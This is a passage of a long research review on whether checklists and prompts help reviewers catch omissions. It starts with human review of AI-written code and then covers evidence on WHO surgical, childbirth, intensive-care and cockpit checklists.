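Researchers interviewed and observed 15 software engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) and concluded that AI assistants shift thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. But many people who use AI-written code do little reviewing. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code mentioned running it, 19.4% mentioned reading it and only 2.0% mentioned asking a colleague.

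The practitioner articles collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) include a checklist that covers security, logic and quality. *AIRA* (2026) presents a more formal list, on which the reviewer marks each item as pass, fail or unknown. A fail requires a file name, a line number and a description, but a pass requires no evidence, so a hurried reviewer can pass an item without checking it. Requiring a line number also makes omissions harder to record, since a missing check isn't on any line. *AIRA*'s evaluation included scans of 1,910 files from projects by AI and human programmers, but did not measure whether the list helps reviewers catch more problems.

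No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has compared how people review AI-generated code with and without a checklist, rubric or completeness prompt. Researchers have asked coding agents to consider missing details, for example in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), but that doesn't show how such a prompt would affect a human reviewer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check a coding agent's work without checklists or similar aids. Thirty-six people who knew Python each used an agent to write six short functions from a written brief. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

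Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

One hidden defect was an omission. The agent's billing function ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted from a customer's charges. Participants fixed this defect in 75% of cases, the highest rate for any task, compared with 8% for the hardest defect. The task explicitly distinguished refunds from other amounts, which may have given participants something to look for. A single example can't show whether omissions are generally easier or harder to find.

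Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so failing to check at all was not the main problem. In 23 cases the extra checking was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and they fixed the defect in 26 of these. A list of requirements to test might lead more people to make specific checks, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not try one.

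Reviewers could use the original prompt as a simple checklist of requirements. In an experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-generated and shown with the prompts that had supposedly produced it. Participants looked longer at the labelled code, and 14 used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check against or as background. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found. Comparing code with the prompt could reveal a requirement that the AI missed, but not one that the developer left out of the prompt.

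It is also unclear how long an instruction would keep working. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers read theirs once, before a single review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that alertness can fade quickly. Forcing reviewers to respond may not solve this, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text.

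## The WHO surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and most operating theatres now have to use it. The reviewers in the code experiments worked alone and used their checklist in a single sitting, whereas surgical teams use theirs together, with many patients over many years. Researchers have therefore been able to study whether a checklist improves results for patients and how well teams carry it out in daily work.

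In surgery, an omission is usually a step that nobody carried out or a fact that nobody mentioned. Like a gap in a document, it is hard to notice because everything else looks normal. If nobody gives the patient an antibiotic before the first cut, the operation looks like any other, and an infection may appear only days later.

### Nineteen items and three pauses

The team stops before anaesthesia (the sign-in), before the first cut (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out). WHO recommends that at the time-out and sign-out, one person, usually a nurse, announces each item and another, usually the surgeon, confirms it.

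The table sorts the checklist's 19 items by what the team has to do. It draws on *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which reports the first test of the checklist, and on *Surgical Safety Checklist* (ACHC, 2024), a version from an American accreditation body.

| Pause | Items that check a step or a fact | Items that make people speak |
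|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Patient's identity, operation, site and consent; mark on the site; anaesthesia machine and drugs; pulse oximeter; allergies; airway problems; preparation for heavy blood loss | None |
| Time-out | Patient's identity, operation and site; antibiotics in the past 60 minutes; display of scans | Introductions by name and role; surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; anaesthetist's concerns; nurses' report on sterility and equipment |
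| Sign-out | Name of the operation; count of instruments, sponges and needles; label on any specimen | Equipment problems; main concerns for recovery |

The division is not strict, since the nurses' report also includes a check on sterility.

The antibiotic item is a presence check made while the team can still act on the answer. ACHC's version has boxes for "yes" and "not applicable" but none for "no", so a team that has forgotten the drug must give it or leave the item blank.

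"Are there any patient-specific concerns?" is an open completeness prompt. The team introductions are meant to help reveal omissions indirectly, by making it easier for junior staff to speak up later.

ACHC states that the list is not comprehensive and encourages hospitals to adapt it. Many do, so studies of "the WHO checklist" often test slightly different lists.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and another 3,955 afterward. All were at least 16 years old and had non-cardiac surgery.

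| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 30 days | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Had a major complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Had an infection of the surgical site | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Received antibiotics at the right time, if needed | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Received all six safety measures the study tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

The antibiotic figures come closest to a count of omissions. The share of patients who needed antibiotics but did not get them at the right time fell from 44% before the checklist to 17% afterwards.

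Better timing of antibiotics could explain some of the fall in infections. Haynes and colleagues cite research in which timely antibiotics cut infections by 33% to 88%. If all patients benefited equally, raising timely use from 56% to 83% would lower the infection rate by about 11% at the bottom of that range and 47% at the top. The actual fall was 45%, so better timing could account for nearly all of it only if antibiotics worked about as well as in the most favourable research.

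At one hospital, timely antibiotic use rose from 30% to 96% and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist had caught a step that staff often forgot. This hospital accounts for about a third of the overall fall in complications, but the overall result remained statistically significant when the researchers left out any single hospital.

Another hospital took all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The items that make people speak, such as introductions and briefings, may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams carried them out. Something other than the checklist may also have caused the fall.

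The checklist was one of several changes made during this study. The researchers also told each hospital where its care was deficient, supplied a training video and visited every site, and three hospitals changed where patients received their antibiotics. A before-and-after study can show that results improved in the same operating rooms and that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but not which change was responsible.

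Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the project either way. The study lasted less than a year, so a gradual improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain the drop. But data collection resumed in the first week of checklist use and usually took less than three months, so the results provide little evidence about routine use.

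### The Ontario study

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when hospitals across the province adopted checklists. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. For each of 101 hospitals, the researchers compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist with one beginning three months after.

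The two periods included 109,341 and 106,370 operations. After adjustment for differences between the patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range is compatible with a modest benefit, which could matter a great deal across so many operations, but it rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

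The Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery, so its results did not depend on enthusiastic volunteers. But like the earlier study, it had no comparison group without the checklist. Urbach and colleagues point out that surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look better.

The complication counts came from administrative records, which may have missed some cases. Deaths are harder to miss, but most Ontario patients had day surgery, which few people die from. Even among patients who stayed in hospital, the fall in the death rate from 1.71% to 1.58% could be due to chance.

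The main gap is that nobody watched how the teams used the checklist. Suppose using it properly cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight-hospital study, but only one team in five uses it that way. Deaths would then fall by about 9%, roughly as they did in Ontario. A less effective checklist that every team used properly could produce the same fall.

### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers from both studies debated the checklist in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick wrote that the evidence did not support the claims made for it, while Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande defended it. Gawande, who helped lead the eight-hospital study, declared that he earns royalties from writing about checklists and other ways to improve healthcare.

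Urbach and Dimick find it implausible that a measure as simple as a checklist could halve deaths. They argue that modern hospitals already required most of the steps on the list and that no single step has been shown to reduce surgical deaths. They also consider before-and-after studies too prone to bias to support such a large claim.

Haynes and Gawande reply that Ontario imposed the checklist without enough support and that Urbach's team measured the results too soon. The timing objection is weak. The Ontario comparison covered the fourth to sixth months after each hospital started using the checklist, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. The eight-hospital study reported its large benefit from data collected from the first week onward.

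Their point about support is stronger. By their own figures, Ontario hospitals used the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The province did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Haynes and Gawande say that England also made the checklist compulsory without much support, and that hospitals there recorded very high use but carried out the checklist unevenly.

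Haynes and Gawande point to better results where hospitals had more help. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but not in other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick reply that deaths did not fall across the state, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme probably differ in other ways. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, but argue that even motivated teams need a tool.

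In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths did not fall in this way among patients admitted without surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely cause. But the checklist was only part of the programme, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Comparing patients by whether the team completed the checklist can be misleading, as results from a Dutch hospital show. Urbach and colleagues report that teams there completed the checklist in full for 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for these patients, but 57% higher for patients whose teams did not complete it at all. Failing to use a new checklist can hardly make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. A more likely explanation is that teams skip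 the checklist when a patient is in immediate danger, which would also make the results for completed checklists look too good.

Both sides want hospitals to keep using the checklist. Urbach and Dimick think its real benefits are better teamwork, more involvement of nurses and greater staff satisfaction.

### A randomised trial in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial, in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties all adopted the checklist, but they started three to four weeks apart, in random order.

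For part of the trial, some specialties were using the checklist while others were still waiting to start. If complications had fallen because of a change that affected both hospitals at once, the waiting specialties should have improved too. The Ontario and eight-hospital studies had no such comparison.

Complications fell from 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which teams used all three parts. Patients also went home 0.8 days sooner on average, with no significant change in the length of surgery or the time spent in the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop could be due to chance.

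Urbach and Dimick criticise the trial for leaving out operations in which teams failed to use the whole checklist. But Haugen and colleagues also reported a complication rate of 12.4% for all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced, including those in which teams used only part of it or none. Leaving out those operations therefore made little difference.

A bigger problem is that the study had only five specialties, too few for drawing lots to balance them very well. Orthopaedic surgery started first, so its share of operations rose from 33% before the checklist to 55% among those that used the full checklist. Orthopaedic patients also had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After the researchers adjusted for this, for time and for other differences, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. But they did not calculate how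 similar results were within each specialty, so the statistics may overstate how certain the benefit is.

### A less than consistent dose-response

If the checklist itself prevents complications, patients should do better when teams use more of it, a pattern called a dose-response relationship. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in three of the five specialties in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*. The table compares the odds of two complications with those in 1,398 operations before the checklist. A value of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds halved.

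| Parts of the checklist used | Operations | Respiratory complications | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| One | 109 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Two | 196 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1,743 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Respiratory complications followed the expected pattern. Infections were lowest when teams used the whole checklist, but they also fell by about half when teams used none of it.

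Antibiotics don't explain this. The share of patients who received them before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 68.5% when teams used all three parts of the checklist, but fell to 46.1% when they used none. Infections still fell in the second group, so something besides the checklist may have reduced them, or doctors may have recorded fewer. The group also had only ten infections, so chance may have played a part.

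The trial is good evidence that introducing the checklist, with training and feedback, reduced complications. The dose-response result adds less because the teams chose how much of the list to use, and, as in the Dutch hospital, teams that skipped parts of it may have treated different kinds of patients.

Members of the research group also gave advice in the operating rooms and put up posters showing how often teams used the list. Even with this help, teams used all three parts in only about three-quarters of operations, and use could well drop after such coaching ends.

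### What teams record and what they do

Most hospitals judge checklist use by forms or ticks in the electronic record. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared these ticks with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen between August and October 2021. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items. The researchers counted an item as done if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time.

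| Pause | Items done, according to the recordings | Items done, according to the patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 57% | 92% |
| All three | 47% | 89% |

Teams held a sign-in and a time-out in all 45 operations, so a hospital that checked only whether these pauses took place would have found perfect use. They held a sign-out in 36 operations (80%), although the records showed a sign-out in 93%.

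The recordings probably understate how many checks took place. A nurse who saw that the pulse oximeter was working, but said nothing, would not have received credit. On the other hand, staff had agreed to the filming and may have been more careful than usual. Neither problem explains why staff had ticked nearly every item in 31 of the 45 records.

The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticked the items. The surgeon did the talking in 43 of the 45 time-outs, presumably often from memory, though Møller and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked at the screen. If surgeons recite the list from memory, they lose much of its benefit.

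The time-out took a median of about 40 seconds, and the sign-in just under two minutes. The checklist is therefore quick, but 40 seconds is little time to discuss what might go wrong.

Observational studies have found that surgical teams do not always use the checklist as reported or required. Hospitals in Colorado reported that they used it as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found shortcomings when trained observers recorded 854 cases in ten hospitals. In *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication*, teams were required to complete the checklist but referred to it in only three of ten operations. In one case, someone filled in the form in silence.

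Some staff complete the form after the moment for the check has passed. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room*, a study of a revised WHO checklist, reports that most sign-ins took place after the time-out. In most cases a nurse assistant handed the list to the nurse anaesthetist, who completed it without the rest of the team. By then the patient was under anaesthesia, so a question about a difficult airway came too late to change the plan.

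Before the list was revised, teams in the same study most often left out the surgeon's critical steps, the expected duration and the expected blood loss at the time-out. At the sign-out, they most often left out the specimen label and a question about what the team could learn from the operation. On 187 paper checklists in *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital*, staff left the introductions blank more often than any other item.

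Most of these items require people to speak. They take more effort than answering yes or no, and skipping them has no immediate consequence. If better communication explains part of the checklist's benefit, as Haynes and Gawande believe, teams may be dropping some of its most useful items.

Some hospitals do better. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports on a Swiss university hospital two years after it introduced the checklist. Observers watched 72 time-outs, and teams read the whole list in 87% of them. But the teams knew they were being watched, and openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of all the pauses, including sign-outs.

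### Errors that go unchallenged when the list is complete

A team can also mention every item and still miss an error. Two senior surgeons in a German children's surgery department tested this by making false statements during the time-out in 120 randomly chosen cases out of 1,800 operations over 16 months. They misstated the patient's name, age, sex or allergies, or the operation, site or side. Their colleagues in the operating room did not know about the experiment.

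Someone challenged the surgeon in 65 of the 120 cases (54%). The researchers had expected more than 90%. Teams challenged 77% of errors about the patient's sex but only 30% of errors about age. They never corrected a true statement in these cases.

The 54% detection rate is for planted errors, not for mistakes that arise in ordinary work. Most of the planted errors were false statements, such as saying that a child with a recorded amoxicillin allergy had no allergy. The experiment did not test whether anyone would notice if the surgeon forgot to mention allergies.

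Some people may have noticed an error and kept quiet. Anaesthetists made 64% of the challenges and nurses 28%, while surgical trainees made 6% and medical students 1%. Trainees and students may have paid less attention or been reluctant to contradict a senior surgeon, but the researchers did not ask them. The ethics committee also required the surgeon to correct the error at the end of the doctors' part of the time-out, which gave people little time to object.

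Teams completed every item of the time-out in all 120 cases. In terms of the earlier model, execution was perfect, but the check gave the right answer only about half the time. If a team mentioned only 47% of the items, as in Copenhagen, and challenged 54% of the errors in them, it would catch about a quarter of all the errors. This is only a rough illustration of how two moderate weaknesses can combine, because the two figures come from different hospitals.

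### Whether use gets worse over time

Surgeons and researchers sometimes speak of "checklist fatigue", meaning that people become less careful as lists multiply or grow familiar. This is a plausible explanation for the Copenhagen results, but the study doesn't demonstrate it, because the researchers observed the teams during a single period and the teams may never have used the list fully.

The same is true of the Colorado observations and of *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* (2026), a survey in the Chinese city of Zhongshan. Staff scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out at a rate of only 45%. Rates were lower on late-night shifts, under weak supervision and when a junior member of staff started the time-out. These results suggest that more teaching about the list would not be enough, but they don't show that use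 had fallen.

Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) came closer to a follow-up in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*. They observed 100 operations at one of the eight hospitals in the original study and 100 at a similar hospital nearby, which had introduced the checklist independently.

| Pause | Original study hospital | Neighbouring hospital |
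|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 96% | 31% |
| Time-out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign-out | 22% | 9% |

The original hospital still held nearly all its sign-ins and time-outs after the study ended, so heavy use doesn't always fade. Its sign-out rate was low, but the eight-hospital study had not measured how often teams held this final discussion. The rate may have fallen, or it may always have been low.

Holding the pause did not guarantee that everyone took part. At the original hospital, nurses alone led the checklist. At the neighbouring hospital, surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the lead, and the different professions were more often engaged during the sign-in and time-out. Sharing the lead might improve attention, but the hospitals differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

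*No signs of check-list fatigue*, a study in three Swiss hospitals that already used the time-out, tested whether adding a second briefing during the operation made the time-out worse. The quality of the time-out improved. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed tolerance for checklists, but the new project may have renewed interest in the old routine. The study also doesn't show what happens after years of repetition.

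In Ontario, reported use of the checklist rose from 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 to at least 98% afterwards. Given the Copenhagen results, such figures can't rule out a decline in how much of the checklist teams actually complete. To detect one, researchers would have to observe the same operating rooms soon after the checklist arrives and again years later, using the same definition of a completed item, and none of these studies did that.

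## Childbirth and intensive-care checklists, with and without prompting

Researchers in Uttar Pradesh, India, observed births two months after introducing a childbirth checklist. They returned to the same facilities about a year after the start, when the coaches who had encouraged its use were gone, to see whether staff still used the checklist. Two intensive-care studies also concern the difference between having a checklist and being made to use it. In both, someone was assigned to point out what the doctors had left undone.

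The WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist has 28 items, such as taking the mother's blood pressure and, within a minute of the birth, giving her oxytocin to reduce bleeding. Staff use it at four points: on admission, just before the mother starts pushing, within an hour after the birth, and before she goes home. They can read each item and then do it, or do the work first and then use the list to check for anything they missed, much as a reviewer would with a finished document.

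### Coaching in Uttar Pradesh

*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the BetterBirth trial, which followed 157,689 women at 120 government health facilities. The researchers paired facilities that were similar in number of births, number of staff and distance to a district hospital. In each pair, they randomly chose one facility to receive the checklist with coaching, while the other carried on as before.

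The coaches were nurses from outside the facility. They made 43 day-long visits over eight months: twice a week for the first four months, once a week for the next two, every other week in the seventh and once in the eighth. They watched births, gave feedback and helped staff solve problems such as missing supplies. The programme provided paper copies of the checklist, but no medicines, equipment or clinical training.

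Independent nurses observed births at 15 of the 60 pairs and recorded whether staff carried out 18 of the practices on the list.

| | After 2 months, with coaching twice a week | After 12 months, with coaching over |
|---|---|---|
| Practices done, coached facilities | 73% | 62% |
| Practices done, comparison facilities | 42% | 44% |
| Difference | 31 points | 18 points |
| Coached facilities: checklist used on admission | 56.8% | 17.4% |
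| Coached facilities: checklist used within an hour after birth | 74.3% | 35.1% |
| Coached facilities: oxytocin given soon after birth | 79.5% | 53.9% |

About 58% of the early gain remained (18 of 31 points). Staff gave up the checklist faster than the practices, and its use on admission fell by more than two-thirds. Some practices had probably become habits that staff could keep up without the checklist. Losing the checklist matters less when every birth calls for the same steps than when a reviewer has to find a different gap in each document.

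Semrau and colleagues suggest that facilities may have run out of copies of the checklist, or that staff may have lost enthusiasm or believed they already knew the items. They did not test these explanations.

### Time or the end of coaching

The comparison facilities did not get worse, so the decline was not part of a general fall in standards. By the later observations, the coaches had left and the checklist was no longer new, and either or both of these changes could have caused the decline.

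Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, tried to separate these causes using data from 2,083 births at the coached facilities. Staff carried out 1.3 more of the 18 practices when their facility had received six more coaching visits in the past month. The total number of visits since the start made no clear difference, which suggests the effect of coaching wears off rather than builds up.

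But every facility had the same schedule, so recent visits became rarer almost in step with time. When the researchers adjusted for time, the figure of 1.3 fell to 1.0, which could be due to chance. The share of staff coached in the past month still made a difference. Coaching everyone rather than no one in a given month went with an estimated 3.4 more practices per birth, with a wide margin of error (1.0 to 5.8).

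The end of coaching is therefore the more likely explanation, but the trial can't prove it without having stopped coaching at different times in randomly chosen facilities. Barnhart and colleagues put the later observations at 13 to 17 months after coaching began, so staff may have been without a coach for longer than the four months given in the main report.

Even during the programme, 34% of birth attendants had fewer than five coaching sessions, although nearly all the facilities received all 43 visits. This was presumably because the coaches came only during the day, when not everyone was on duty.

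The better care did not measurably improve health. Within a week of the birth, 15.1% of women in the coached group and 15.3% in the comparison group had died, lost the baby or had a serious complication. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in this risk to an 18% increase, so a modest benefit is possible. The groups did not differ during the months of intensive coaching either.

### A doctor who raised overlooked items

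Every facility in Uttar Pradesh that received the checklist also received coaching, so we can't tell from the trial how much the checklist would have achieved alone. *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care* (Weiss, Moazed and colleagues, 2011) compared checklist use with and without prompting in the medical intensive care unit of a Chicago hospital. The unit's two teams admitted patients on alternate days and used the same daily checklist.

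For 82 days in the summer of 2009, a doctor who was not treating the patients joined one team's rounds as a prompter, with scripted questions about six items. The prompter asked about an item only if the team overlooked it. For example, if nobody mentioned a patient's central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein that can cause infections, the prompter told the team how many days it had been in and asked whether they wanted to keep it.

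The prompter had to raise at least one item on 64.7% of the patient-days (one patient on one day) with rounds. The team overlooked urinary catheters on 41.2% of the days when the item applied, and antibiotics on 36.3%, although both were on the checklist. It rarely overlooked drugs to prevent blood clots (1.5%).

| | Checklist and prompter | Checklist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 140 | 125 |
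| Median days on antibiotics without a confirmed infection | 2 | 3 |
| Median days with a central venous catheter | 3 | 5 |
| Median days with a urinary catheter | 3 | 4 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 22 | 16 |
| Eligible days with drugs to prevent clots | 96% | 76% |
| Died in hospital | 10.0% | 20.8% |

All of these differences except the one for urinary catheters were statistically significant. The death rate with the checklist alone did not differ significantly from the 24.0% in the same season a year earlier, before the unit had a checklist. This suggests that the checklist had little effect without the prompter, but nobody observed how often the unprompted team used it.

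The halving of deaths is hard to believe. It rests on 14 deaths in the prompted group and 26 in the other, and Weiss and colleagues had not expected it. Alternating admissions made the two groups of patients similar, but the doctors may still have differed. With only one team of each kind, a few better doctors on the prompted team could have produced much of the difference.

The pattern of prompts also raises doubts about whether the prompts themselves caused the improvement. The prompted team's use of drugs to prevent clots was 20 points higher, although the prompter hardly ever had to mention them. The prompter had to mention urinary catheters most often, but there was no clear improvement in their use. Doctors who expected questions may have become more careful about everything on the list, or the teams may have differed from the start.

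Software that checks AI-written notes could work like the prompter and flag a note only when it finds a fact missing. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues tested does roughly this. But the Chicago doctors had to answer a colleague standing in front of them, and Weiss and colleagues warn that an electronic prompt may not have the same effect.

### Prompting in 118 Brazilian units

A much larger trial tested prompting more rigorously. In *Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists*, Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 59 Brazilian intensive care units to a programme called CHECKLIST-ICU and 59 to usual care. They assigned whole units, so doctors did not have to switch between two ways of working. The trial included 6,761 patients who stayed in intensive care for more than two days.

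On weekday rounds, a nurse read the checklist aloud and the team responded. The list covered 11 areas of care, including infection, sedation and whether the patient could come off the ventilator. A doctor then wrote down the day's goals and read them to the team. According to the trial's protocol, *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, a nurse went through the goals again between 3 and 5 p.m. and asked the on-call doctor to deal with any still open.

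Staff followed the programme closely, but its effects on care were much more uneven. Critical Care Reviews' *CHECKLIST-ICU*, a summary of the trial, reports that teams used the list on 90.6% of patient-weekdays and that nurses did the afternoon prompting on 89.1%.

| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days with a urinary catheter | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| Ventilated days with small breaths, which protect the lungs | 67.5% | 58.9% |
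| Ventilated days without heavy sedation | 40.5% | 35.0% |
| Patient-days with a central venous catheter | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Eligible days with adequate clot prevention | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Died in hospital within 60 days | 32.9% | 34.8% |

The researchers compared 20 secondary outcomes, and six improved significantly: the first four in the table and staff ratings of teamwork and safety. Only the fall in urinary catheter use remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

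Clot prevention did not improve, although it was on a list that a nurse read aloud almost every weekday. Patients in both groups went without adequate prevention on a quarter of the days when they should have had it. In the earlier model's terms, good execution of the checklist did not ensure that patients received the treatment.

The small difference in deaths disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the usual-care patients being somewhat sicker on arrival. The adjusted odds of death were 1.02 times those under usual care, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.26.

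Less rigorous studies have found more favourable results. IVTeam's *Impact of rounding checklists on patient outcomes* summarises a meta-analysis in which checklists for intensive-care rounds were associated with a 20% lower risk of death in hospital. That figure came from 12 observational studies, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A 20% reduction in the Brazilian trial would have meant an odds ratio of about 0.72, which is outside the trial's confidence interval.

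The trial had no group with a list but no prompting, so it can't show what the prompting added. The programme also lasted no more than six months, too short to show whether staff would keep it up for years. A 2026 Swiss study by Klar, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Implementation of the FAST HUG if WEAK extended ward round checklist*, describes routine use of such lists as still inconsistent, often because of poor design, workload and resistance from staff.

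### Why better care on paper may not reduce harm

Like the surgical checklist, whose effect on deaths is disputed, these checklists can help only if someone acts on the results. In Uttar Pradesh, coached staff checked more women's blood pressure but were no more likely to give magnesium sulphate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure.

Staff may have lacked the means to act. Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019) report in *Unpacking the null* that the coached facilities had on average 2.8 of four essential types of medicine and delivered only 0.2% of babies by caesarean section. In two-thirds of the facilities, a nurse working alone attended at least half of the births.

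A checklist can prompt many more checks but help few patients, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a checklist leads staff to measure blood pressure in 400 more women out of every 1,000, and 12 of these women need treatment. If staff can treat six of them, and treatment prevents serious harm in one case out of three, the checklist protects two women from serious harm. It protects none if staff have no drug to give. Protecting two women in every 1,000 would be worthwhile, but very hard to detect in a trial where about 150 of every 1,000 women had a bad outcome.

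Staff can also do only part of a step. Coached staff placed 79% of newborns against the mother's skin, but only 19% of babies stayed there for the recommended hour. The rate of proper hand hygiene was 35%. The observers recorded whether staff took a blood pressure reading, but not whether they took it correctly.

In Brazil, the clearest improvement in care was that patients spent fewer days with urinary catheters, but this did not reduce catheter-related urinary infections. The infection rate, calculated from the published counts, was 6.6 per 1,000 patient-days under the programme and 6.0 under usual care. One possible reason is that doctors removed catheters mainly from patients who were unlikely to get an infection anyway.

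A later analysis of the Indian data, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020), can be read as supporting the checklist. It covered 3,274 observed births at coached and comparison facilities. For each additional practice that staff carried out, the odds that a live-born baby would die within a week were 22% lower. No single practice was clearly linked with deaths.

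If the practices themselves caused this difference, the gain that remained after coaching ended, roughly three more practices per birth, would have cut the odds of death by about half (1 − 0.78³ = 0.53). The trial found no such effect. Much of the link probably has other causes. Well-run facilities may carry out more of the practices and also provide better care in other ways, and staff don't usually weigh or start breastfeeding a baby who dies soon after birth.

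The coaching may have saved lives in quieter facilities, where staff had more time to use the list. Delaney and colleagues estimated that during intensive coaching, in facilities with fewer than 95 births a month, 17 of every 1,000 babies were stillborn or died within a week at coached facilities, compared with 38 at the others. The difference disappeared once visits became less frequent. The researchers looked at 30 facility characteristics after the trial ended and left out patients sent elsewhere, so a new trial is needed to confirm the finding.

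*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) combined the Indian trial with two smaller ones in Indonesia and Pakistan. Staff with the checklist carried out 3.6 more of 15 practices per birth, but deaths did not differ significantly across the 169,511 births. When the analysis included only facilities and months with observers present, the checklist group had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births.

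Being watched may have led staff to use the list more seriously, much as a prompter would. But many of the largest improvements were in care after the birth, which can't prevent a stillbirth. Deaths in the first week did not fall significantly even in this smaller group. Kaplan and colleagues report that another trial of the checklist is under way in several sub-Saharan African countries.

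## Cockpit checklists and crews who skip them

The Chicago intensive care unit needed an extra doctor to raise the items its team had overlooked. On an airliner, one of the two pilots can do this by reading the checklist aloud to the other. Many aircraft also carry recorders that log control movements on every flight, whatever the pilots say or tick. Hospitals rarely have such evidence of whether staff carry out a check.

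### Reading first or checking afterwards

With a do-list, or read-do checklist, a pilot reads an item, someone carries it out, and the pilot reads the next one. Crews use do-lists mostly in emergencies, which are too rare for anyone to know the steps by heart. If the reader loses their place and skips a line, there is no second pass to catch the mistake.

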